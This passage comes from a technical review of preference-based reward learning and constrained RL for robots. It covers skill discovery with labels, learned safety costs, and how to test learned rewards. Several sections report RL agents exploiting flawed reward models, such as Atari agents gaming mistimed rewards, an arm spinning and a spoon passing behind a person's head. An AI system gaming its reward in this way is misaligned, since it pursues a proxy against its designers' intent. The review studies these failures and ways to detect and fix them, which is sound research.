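Hussonnois and colleagues prove that comparisons become less useful as the number of relevant kinds, K, grows. Let p be the share of irrelevant segments, with the rest spread evenly over the kinds. A category label says something about a relevant kind with probability 1 − p, whatever K is. For comparisons, they assume that the algorithm first chooses a kind and then draws two segments. The answer is informative if the first segment shows that kind and the second doesn't, which has probability

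q(1 − q), where q = (1 − p)/K

If half of all segments are irrelevant, category labels are informative 50 per cent of the time, while comparisons are informative 19 per cent of the time with two kinds and 3 per cent with 16.

Comparisons do badly here because the algorithm chooses the kind of behaviour before it draws the clips, while a person giving a category label chooses it after watching. Even with category labels, each kind gets fewer labels as the number of kinds grows. Out of 1,400 labels, 700 would be relevant, or 350 per kind with two kinds but only about 44 with 16.

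#### Tests of category labels

The researchers tested this in a round room with 2, 4, 8, 12 or 16 target sectors, using 1,400 labels or comparisons. With four or more sectors, HaSD became much worse at covering all the targets, even though they had extended it to handle several kinds. SRSD covered the targets more evenly.

They also tested four simulated robots on running, jumping and similar tasks. SRSD generally beat methods without labels, and even with only 40 labels it beat one of them. This was partly expected, because the kinds of behaviour that the scripted labeller recognised were the test tasks themselves. The comparison with HaSD is fairer, and SRSD's lead over HaSD was statistically clear only after further training on each task.

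When the program picked clips at random, only 15 per cent showed relevant behaviour for the four-legged robot and 2 per cent for the one-legged robot. SRSD therefore uses its own predictor to sort candidate clips into groups, drops those predicted to be irrelevant, and takes equal numbers from the remaining groups. This raised the share of relevant clips above half for every robot.

The only human labels came from the researchers, who judged 400 path images in about 20 minutes. They disagreed with the scripted labeller 30 per cent of the time, often because they accepted paths that ended just outside a target. The skills trained on human labels looked similar to those trained on scripted labels. Human labels for jumping or running would be a harder test, since a still image of a path doesn't show how the robot moved.

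### Training a classifier on wanted and unwanted videos

*Do's and Don'ts* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) presents DoDont, which usually needs just eight videos, four of wanted behaviour and four of unwanted. DoDont gives each pair of consecutive frames its video's label and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. It then freezes the classifier and multiplies METRA's reward by the classifier's output, much as COLLIE does with its guidance signal.

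With METRA alone, a simulated four-legged robot learned to move by rolling. The researchers then used videos of running as examples of wanted behaviour and videos of random movement as examples of unwanted behaviour. The robot learned to run upright, including in directions that no video showed. Even one video of each kind was enough. When the researchers rewarded wanted behaviour without penalising unwanted behaviour, the running score fell at first and took a long time to recover.

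They also compared the classifier with hand-written signals. A signal of 1 on safe ground and 0 on hazardous ground performed very well, as expected for such a simple rule. But a signal that subtracted a flipping score from a running score failed for the cheetah robot, because running sometimes tipped its body far enough to trigger the penalty. The classifier did better in that case, so it is most useful when the rule is hard to write down.

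The videos must come from the same environment, so someone needs a robot that already runs well. A classifier trained on so few videos can also learn the wrong distinction. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2025) gave the classifier images with a coloured floor, which METRA needs to tell directions apart. The classifier used the floor's colour instead of the robot's posture, and the cheetah robot flipped in more than 35 per cent of episodes. DoDont had avoided this by showing the classifier a plain floor and giving the agent exact state measurements.

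Rho and colleagues argue that this kind of guidance is too general for humanoids with many joints, and they base skills on recorded human motions instead. Their experiments don't include DoDont, so they don't test its limits on such robots.

### Replacing the labeller with a foundation model

Yang and colleagues' method, FoG, uses foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data, to judge the robot's states. A designer describes wanted and unwanted behaviour in words. FoG then multiplies METRA's reward by 1 in acceptable states and by a smaller number, α, in others.

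If the state is a list of measurements, ChatGPT or Claude writes a short program that classifies states as acceptable or unacceptable. For the cheetah robot, the program checked whether the body had tipped by more than 90 degrees. If the state is an image, CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same latent space, checks which of two descriptions is closer to the image.

With state measurements as input, METRA's cheetah robot flipped half the time, while FoG's learned not to. With images as input, METRA's flipped in more than 70 per cent of episodes. FoG's flipped least among the methods whose robots covered a similar amount of ground.

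The method can also handle descriptions that are hard to turn into a formula, such as "twisted", for which a designer would otherwise need human labels. Ten people watched pairs of humanoid skills and chose FoG's as more twisted than METRA's 90 per cent of the time.

Most tests set α to 0, which removes all reward in unacceptable states. This can stop a robot from exploring. A four-legged robot trained this way flipped in fewer than 20 per cent of episodes but stayed near its starting point. With α at 0.1, it stopped flipping altogether and explored much more.

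FoG had trouble with two instructions at once. When the designers told the cheetah robot not to flip and to avoid the area on the right, it followed only the first instruction. CLIP also could not directly recognise "right", so the designers had to describe that area by the colour of its floor. The generated programs may contain mistakes, but they are short enough for a designer to read before training. CLIP's scores are harder to check, and an agent trained on these scores alone learned only static poses.

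### Learning a cost from safe and unsafe segments

These methods all combine safety and travel in one reward, whereas constrained reinforcement learning treats safety as a separate cost. The agent maximises its return while keeping its expected total cost at or below a limit d. A common algorithm subtracts a penalty of λ times the cost from the reward, and raises λ during training whenever the average cost exceeds d.

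In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) learn the cost from segments labelled safe or unsafe. A single unsafe state makes the whole segment unsafe, so the probability that a segment is safe is the product of the probabilities that each step is safe. If each of 100 steps has a 95 per cent probability of being safe, the product is 0.6 per cent, and products this small make training unstable.

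The researchers avoid the product by giving every step its segment's label and training an ordinary classifier. With enough data, it learns

p_safe(s, a) = g / (g + b)

where g and b are how often the step occurs in safe and unsafe segments. A step has a cost of 1 if this probability is below one half, and 0 otherwise. An unsafe step never occurs in a safe segment, so its cost is always 1. A harmless step beside a hole might occur in 30 safe segments and 40 unsafe ones. Its probability is 0.43, so it also gets a cost of 1. If the labels are correct and cover every state, all errors are on the side of caution.

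In seven of 11 tasks, the resulting agents earned about 80 per cent or more of the return of the best agent trained on the true cost. But the hardest tasks needed labels for single steps, because the robot touched small obstacles only briefly. The driving tasks also needed them, because early behaviour was so dangerous that every long segment would have been unsafe. The scripted evaluator could label single steps easily, but people would find this slow.

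A cost learned from one robot can sometimes be used to train another. Chirra and colleagues learned a cost from a simple robot, using only information about its surroundings, and then trained a four-legged robot on it without new labels. In two tasks, the four-legged robot did nearly as well as with the true cost.

Other researchers have tried to locate unsafe steps more precisely. *TraCeS* (2025) uses labels on whole runs to learn how much each step contributed to a violation. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), a person only has to stop a run when it becomes unsafe, which also shows roughly when the trouble began.

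### When a learned cost is too low

A cost fitted to comparisons can have the opposite fault. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, point out that a Bradley-Terry model can rank runs correctly but underestimate how bad the worst ones are. Suppose nine runs have a true cost of 10 each and a tenth has a cost of 200, because one collision leads to others. The true average is 29. A model that gives the last run a cost of 30 produces the same ranking but an average of 12. If the limit on average cost is 20, the agent appears to be within it but actually exceeds it.

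Their method, PbCRL, uses comparisons together with safe and unsafe labels. It places the limit at 0 on the learned scale and trains unsafe runs towards costs above a margin δ, using the loss

−log [1 / (1 + exp(−(Ĉ − δ)))]

where Ĉ is the run's predicted cost. If Ĉ is 1, the loss without a margin has a slope of −0.27. With δ at 1 the slope is −0.5, so training pushes the cost up almost twice as hard. The table shows average return, then true cost, in three navigation tasks.

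| Task and cost limit | True cost known | Plain Bradley-Terry | Chirra and colleagues | PbCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal, 20 | 23.5 / 20.7 | 24.3 / 27.0 | 5.8 / 8.2 | 23.4 / 18.5 |
| Push an object, 35 | 4.8 / 36.2 | 4.1 / 41.9 | 1.1 / 20.1 | 3.2 / 34.9 |
| Press buttons, 40 | 9.0 / 38.3 | 9.0 / 50.8 | −2.0 / 4.3 | 8.7 / 37.5 |

Agents trained with the plain model exceed the limit in all three tasks. Those trained with Chirra and colleagues' method are so cautious that they achieve little. In Chirra and colleagues' own tests, agents trained with the method did well at reaching goals, but those tests used single-step labels and a looser limit. Li and colleagues attribute the agents' caution to learning from segments, which fits the bias that Chirra and colleagues predicted.

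The margin δ must be set carefully. In the first two tasks, a δ of 0.1 helped only slightly and a δ of 2 made agents too cautious. The researchers could see this because they knew the true cost, which a designer relying on human labels wouldn't know. PbCRL adjusts δ during training until the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the labelled share. But it assumes that the labels contain no mistakes, and a single mislabelled near miss would shift the labelled share.

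### A penalty, a multiplier and a limit near the same hazard

Suppose the walking robot earns 1 point per metre north and can choose between three routes. It can walk straight ahead and cover 20 metres, 4 of them through a hazard. It can cut across a corner of the hazard and cover 18 metres, 1 of them in the hazard. Or it can go all the way around the hazard and cover 15 metres before time runs out.

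| Signal in the hazard | Straight ahead | Cut the corner | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | **20** | 18 | 15 |
| Penalty of 1 per metre | 16 | **17** | 15 |
| Penalty of 5 per metre | 0 | 13 | **15** |
| Reward multiplied by 0.2 | 16.8 | **17.2** | 15 |
| Reward multiplied by 0 | 16 | **17** | 15 |
| Limit of 0 metres | Not allowed | Not allowed | **15** |

As with COLLIE's signal, even a multiplier of 0 doesn't keep the robot out of the hazard. The difference is larger if the hazard blocks the whole way and the robot must cross it or stop after 8 metres. With a multiplier of 0, the robot crosses because crossing still earns 16 points, but with a penalty of 5 or a limit of 0, it stops.

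A penalty works only if its size suits the rest of the reward. If the designer triples the reward for travel and leaves the penalty at 5, cutting the corner earns 49 points and the detour 45, so the robot enters the hazard again. With the multiplier or the limit, the robot's choices stay the same when the travel reward triples. A multiplier is therefore convenient for skill discovery, where the size of the travel reward changes as the agent learns. In a test with a hazardous area, Kim and colleagues found that no version that added the classifier's output did as well as the one that multiplied by it, though they accept that careful tuning might have eliminated the difference.

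A limit is the best choice when the robot must stay out of the hazard, provided the learned cost is accurate. But most algorithms enforce the limit only on average, and the robot may still enter the hazard while learning. An average limit of 1 metre per run would allow one run straight through the hazard for every three that avoid it.

Each experiment with learned costs trained a policy for one task, not a repertoire. With many skills, a limit on the average cost across skills could let one skill cross the hazard every time as long as enough others avoided it, so a designer would need to set a limit for each skill.

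## How the learned signal goes wrong and how to test it

A penalty, a multiplier or a limit keeps the walking robot out of a hole only if the learned signal is accurate near holes. Training curves rarely show whether the signal is accurate, because an agent's predicted return normally rises during training no matter how bad the reward model is.

### Predicted reward rises while behaviour gets worse

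Training an agent on a reward model searches for behaviour that the model scores highly, which may be good behaviour or behaviour that the model overrates. Suppose 100 behaviours are equally good and the model misjudges each by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the model overrates the top scorer by about 2.5 points. With a million such behaviours, the average rises to about 4.9 points, so a wider search finds larger errors in the same model.

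Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when nobody corrects these errors in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They first trained agents on nine games using demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips, and they kept adding new labels during training. Most labels came from a script that used the game's score. The researchers then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

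The new agent, trained on a finished reward model, did not do significantly better than the original agents in any game, even though a finished model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and its predicted reward rose while its game score fell sharply.

The researchers partly blame timing. The reward models generally matched the game's score better over 1,000 steps than over 25, and an agent can exploit a slightly mistimed reward. For example, if a model gives the reward just before the agent picks up a key, the agent can approach the key repeatedly without taking it.

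The agent also exploited the reward model while labels were still arriving, but this didn't last. The agent's latest clips showed the exploit, labellers marked it down, and the next version of the reward model no longer rewarded it.

### Accurate on labels, useless for training

A reward model can also pass the usual test of predicting comparisons it hasn't seen and still train a bad policy. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) showed this in three simulated tasks. A two-jointed arm had to reach a target, and a robot had to feed a person with a spoon or scratch an itch on a person's arm. To get runs of varying quality, the researchers replaced anywhere from none to all of an expert's actions with random ones. A script compared every possible pair of 324 runs, which gave 52,326 error-free labels.

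| Task | Unseen comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The problem was the learned reward, not the reinforcement learning algorithm. In the feeding task, the learned reward gave the bad policy a return of 277 and a policy trained on the true reward only 124, and the order was the same in the other two tasks. This check is worth copying because it can also show when the algorithm is the problem. In a cheetah running task with the same number of labels, the learned reward gave the good policy 816 and the newly trained one 191, so it ranked them correctly and the algorithm had failed to optimise it.

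In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Joint speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the model learned a small positive weight on speed. A weight of 0.01, for example, adds only 0.05 to the reward at a speed of 5, which barely affects a comparison, but it adds 5 at a speed of 500, which may outweigh everything else.

The feeding robot moved its spoon past the person's mouth and behind the head. Nearly all the recorded runs approached the mouth from the front, where signed distance to the mouth predicts labels about as well as absolute distance. But signed distance keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the learned reward kept rising.

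Causal confusion occurs when a model relies on something that merely accompanies the real cause in the training data. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term "reward confusion" when this happens in reward learning. It also describes a related problem, goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns the wrong goal. In the game CoinRun, the coin is always on the right, and agents can learn to run right instead of getting the coin. This can happen even with a correct reward, so a perfect reward model doesn't guarantee a good policy in new surroundings.

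### What makes the confusion worse

More labels of the same kind helped only partly. When Tien and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 780 to 7,140 and then 52,326, success at feeding rose from 6 to 44 to 60 per cent. Success at reaching rose only from 4 to 5 to 10 per cent, and the true return on that task fell from −13 to −43. The model can't learn how bad spinning is from extra comparisons of ordinary arm movements.

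Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved results on the reaching task. It didn't help with feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which is relevant to the task.

Leaving inputs out of the reward model can be worse. In another feeding experiment, hiding the food from the reward model cut success from 97 to 4 per cent. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without seeing the food, so a reward model may need information that the policy can do without. A designer should check that the reward model receives everything people can see in the clips.

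Wrong labels also hurt the policies, often without lowering accuracy on unseen comparisons. Some models with 99.5 per cent accuracy produced worse policies than models that had trained on less data and reached 98.5 per cent.

These experiments show that the failure can be severe, but not how common it is, because the researchers looked for tasks that exhibit it.

### How a small average error becomes a large loss

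Both failures arise because the agent visits different states from those in the labelled data. If the reward model's average error per step on that data is ε, and a behaviour makes up a share p of the data, the average error on that behaviour can be as large as ε/p. For example, if ε is 0.01 and spinning occurs in one step out of 10,000, the model could overrate spinning by 100 points per step. An agent that spins all the time would collect this excess reward at every step.

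More generally, let C be the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often a policy visits them and how often they appear in the data. The average error under that policy is then at most Cε. If C is large enough to cover both the best policy and the one that scores highest on the learned reward, choosing the second loses at most

2Cε

of true reward per step.

If the data cover everything the agent could do, a low enough error therefore guarantees a good policy. But no fixed error above zero is low enough for every dataset, because C can be arbitrarily large, and it is infinite if the agent reaches states missing from the data. Accuracy on comparisons is an even weaker guide to policy quality than ε, since a model can order two segments correctly while badly misjudging the difference in reward between them.

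Tien and colleagues estimated how far the agents' behaviour had moved from the labelled data, using a symmetric KL divergence. In the feeding task, the divergence was 4.7 when the reward model's input included information about the food and 45.7 when it didn't.

### Benchmarks that any reward can pass

Offline training limits this drift by keeping the agent close to recorded behaviour, but creates a different problem for testing. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, replaced every reward in 17 datasets, mostly from D4RL, with either the dataset's average reward or zero. They trained agents on these datasets with an offline algorithm that imitates recorded actions, giving more weight to better ones. The table shows true returns on five of the datasets.

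| Dataset | True reward | Average everywhere | Zero everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah robot, half-trained policy | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 |
| Cheetah robot, expert | 468 | 511 | 493 |
| One-legged robot, half-trained policy | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 |
| Medium maze | 135 | 31 | 35 |
| Merging traffic, random policy | 160 | 85 | 86 |

When all rewards are zero, no action looks better than another, so the algorithm imitates all the recorded behaviour. This works well if the recordings are good, but it fails in the maze, where the recorded agent wandered between random goals.

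The one-legged robot did better with the average reward than with zero reward in all five of its datasets, probably because its episodes end when it falls, so a positive constant rewards staying upright. A reward model could therefore do well on this robot just because it adds a positive constant to its rewards, and comparisons of equal-length segments don't determine that constant.

Such datasets can't separate good methods from bad ones. Shin and colleagues trained reward models using five ways of choosing questions. On the half-trained cheetah data, the resulting agents scored between 94 and 103 per cent of what an agent trained on the true reward scored, whereas in the medium maze they scored between 44 and 86 per cent.

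To choose better datasets, the researchers calculated

(T − best baseline) / (T − worst baseline)

where T is the score with the true reward and the baselines are the average reward, zero reward and a random policy. The medium maze gets 86 per cent and the half-trained cheetah data 2.5 per cent. Only five of the 17 datasets passed their threshold of 20 per cent.

Every offline experiment should therefore include control runs that keep the algorithm and data the same but replace the learned reward. One control uses zero reward and another a positive constant. A third could use an untrained reward network, and a fourth a reward model trained on randomly shuffled labels. The rewards in the last two vary between states, so these controls show whether any varying reward would work as well as the learned one.

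A method's score is most informative when compared with the best control. For example, if a new method scored 3,990 on the half-trained cheetah data, it would reach 97 per cent of the true-reward score but close only 5 per cent of the gap between the constant-reward and true-reward scores.

### How scripted teachers flatter a method

A scripted teacher that never errs can also make a method look better than it is. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues trained agents with flawed teachers on two walking tasks and two Meta-World tasks, with ten runs per setting. PEBBLE and a version of the 2017 method learned fairly well from correct labels but often did poorly with the two teachers that give random wrong answers. Allowing for random answers when fitting the reward, as Christiano and colleagues did, helped only marginally.

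Some departures from the perfect teacher helped. On the four-legged robot, agents did better with a teacher that called near-ties equal, or one that skipped pairs of poor segments. Both teachers used a threshold of a tenth of the agent's average return per segment. If the average segment earned 25 points, the first teacher called two segments equal when they differed by less than 2.5, while a perfect teacher would name a winner even if they differed by 0.01.

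This also affects which pairs to ask about. With the teacher that could answer "equal", choosing pairs by the model's uncertainty produced more ties than other rules, but the agent walked better. Mu and colleagues' case against look-alike pairs relied on a teacher that guesses when segments are close. Such pairs are probably less harmful if people have an "equal" button and use it.

Real people combine several of these faults, and they may also want something that the hidden reward doesn't measure.

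### What happened when people gave the labels

Ibarz and colleagues compared labels from their script with labels from contractors who had no experience of reinforcement learning. The human labels gave better results in one game, BeamRider, and clearly worse results in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors gave the wrong answer 5 to 10 per cent of the time. Simulated errors at that rate made results much worse only in Montezuma's Revenge, so labelling errors explain only part of the gap.

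The remaining problems came from people rewarding what looked helpful. In Pong and Breakout they favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart was sometimes worthwhile. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the game's score doesn't, and the agent became passive. These problems would not arise if a script gave the feedback based on the game's score.

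Human labels did better in the largest direct comparison, *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024). The researchers paid about 100 people with no background in robotics to compare clips. They gave the workers instructions and five worked examples, and discarded labels from work that fell below an accuracy threshold on a small set of expert answers. The table shows average scores on nine locomotion datasets. CQL and TD3+BC are offline algorithms, like IQL.

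| Algorithm | Reward model | True reward | Scripted labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Simple network | 82 | 74 | 73 |
| IQL | Transformer | 82 | 70 | 69 |
| CQL | Simple network | 78 | 51 | 50 |
| CQL | Transformer | 78 | 52 | 56 |
| TD3+BC | Simple network | 76 | 75 | 52 |
| TD3+BC | Transformer | 76 | 63 | 72 |

Human and scripted labels lead to similar scores with IQL. With TD3+BC the scores differ, and which labels work better depends on the reward model. The similar IQL scores are only weak evidence that the labels are interchangeable, because Shin and colleagues found that results on some of the same locomotion datasets hardly depend on the reward.

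The results outside D4RL are more informative. In three driving tasks, agents trained with human labels succeeded 71 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for scripted labels and 70 per cent for a hand-written reward that combined eight factors. In five Atari games with 2,000 comparisons each, agents did at least as well with human labels as with scripted ones. In Breakout they scored 34 with human labels and 3 with scripted ones, but the difference was tiny in Pong and Enduro.

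Each result averages only three runs. The filtering also removed much of the disagreement that other projects would face, and on one driving task it helped raise agreement with the experts to 98 per cent.

Few studies use people on this scale. PAWS's test had ten labellers, and COLLIE's used five sets of 40 ratings. In Shin and colleagues' pilot study, six people gave 100 answers each about a maze, and the best version of the method scored 123, against 135 with the true reward. In many other studies the researchers labelled the clips themselves. One reason is the time labelling takes. Ibarz and colleagues assume a rate of 750 labels per hour, so their full set of 6,800 takes about nine hours for one training run on one game.

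### Testing the reward before training on it

The easiest test is to measure the learned reward's accuracy on held-out labels. The designer should hold back whole runs, because two pairs that share a run are not independent. Tien and colleagues tested on 1,770 pairs from 60 separate runs. Low accuracy shows that the fit has failed or that the labels are inconsistent, but high accuracy is evidence only about the kind of behaviour in the test set.

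The next test is to measure how well the learned reward correlates with a known reward, which requires a simulated task that has one. Measuring this for single steps as well as whole runs is useful because a model can rank runs correctly while rewarding the wrong steps within them. Bewley and colleagues found that their reward trees predicted the direction of preferences better than neural networks in two of three flying tasks, yet the resulting policies were no better. Even when the correlation is high, the learned reward can be badly wrong in a few states, and an agent can exploit just one of these if it can reach it repeatedly.

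Plain correlation also penalises harmless differences, such as potential-based shaping. EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, first puts both reward functions into a standard form that removes shaping. It then turns their correlation ρ into a distance:

√((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for rewards that are equivalent in this sense, 0.71 for unrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones. But the distance depends on which states and actions the designer includes. In one experiment, Tien and colleagues measured how far a small and a large reward network each were from the true reward.

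| Reward model | Distance on labelled behaviour | Distance on the agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.23 (ρ = 0.89) | 0.60 (ρ = 0.28) |
| Large network | 0.21 (ρ = 0.91) | 0.71 (ρ = 0.00) |

The large network looked slightly better on the labelled behaviour, but its reward did not correlate with the true reward on the states the agent visited. The designer should therefore calculate EPIC again after a trial training run, using the agent's own behaviour.

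A designer can inspect the learned reward without knowing the true one, by plotting it along clips or calculating how it changes with each input. In the reaching task, this calculation showed that the learned reward rose with joint speed.

A reward tree is easier to read because it sorts states by simple rules, such as whether altitude is below 50, and gives each group one reward. For a task in which one jet chases another, Bewley and colleagues learned a tree with 17 groups. It included the critical altitude rule but missed the ideal distance of 20, because its lowest cut-off for distance was 43. They also found an implausible reward for being far from the other jet and traced it to a single recorded step.

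Trees are easier to inspect, but policies trained on their rewards performed worse. In the three tasks, the best trees lost 12, 4 and 5 per cent of the performance gap between a random policy and one trained with access to the true reward, while neural networks lost almost none. Inspection also helps only if someone recognises a bad rule. For example, a reward that rises as the spoon nears the mouth looks sensible, but it can also reward moving the spoon towards the mouth from behind the head.

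### Testing the policy that comes out

People should then judge the final policy, preferably people who didn't label the training clips and don't know which method produced each run. They should watch whole runs, since short clips can leave out the same consequences that the labellers couldn't see.

Finding rare failures takes many runs. The agent trained on the chase tree flew too low in eight of 500 runs. At that rate, someone watching 20 runs would have a 72 per cent chance of seeing no failures, and someone watching 200 would still have a 4 per cent chance. Some runs should take place in changed surroundings, such as a field with the holes moved, because an agent may have learned a route instead of how to avoid holes.

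Finally, people should compare new clips of the final policy, and the designer should check whether the reward model predicts their answers. They should compare some of these clips with older good behaviour or demonstrations, because if every new clip shows an arm spinning, comparing the new clips with one another shows only which spin people dislike least. A model that predicts 97 per cent of old comparisons but only 60 per cent of new ones has probably failed on the agent's current behaviour. This test does not cover situations that the agent has not yet met.

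### Repairing the signal

The new comparisons can go back into training. The best evidence for continued labelling comes from Atari, where Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. But continued labelling doesn't always work. In a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues ran 50 rounds in which they collected ten runs from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the old runs, and updated the reward model. The reward model's error on test comparisons stayed very low, but the policy stayed poor. A designer should therefore check that each round of labels lowers the learned reward for the exploit.

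Disagreement between the reward models in an ensemble can indicate unfamiliar states. If three models give a step rewards of 5, 1 and 0, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is about 2.2. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean leaves about −0.2, so the agent has little incentive to take that step. This penalty is the reverse of RUNE's exploration bonus. It fails when all the models make the same mistake, which is likely if they train on the same labels. For example, three models trained only on spoons approaching from the front may all give high rewards to a spoon behind the head.

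Keeping the agent near the data directly addresses the change in states, but the method matters. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to tell labelled behaviour from an earlier agent's behaviour, and penalised new agents for steps that looked unlike the labelled data. This made the results worse, apparently because the agents learned to exploit the classifier too, which the researchers had not updated during training. Offline algorithms avoid this by imitating recorded actions, but then the agent can't improve much on the recordings.

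The designer can also change the reward model's training data or inputs. For the feeding robot, a few comparisons in which the spoon overshoots the mouth would help the model distinguish signed from absolute distance. In the scratching task, more data, a larger network and fewer irrelevant inputs all failed. Performance improved greatly only when the model received an extra input indicating whether the robot had just scratched the itch.
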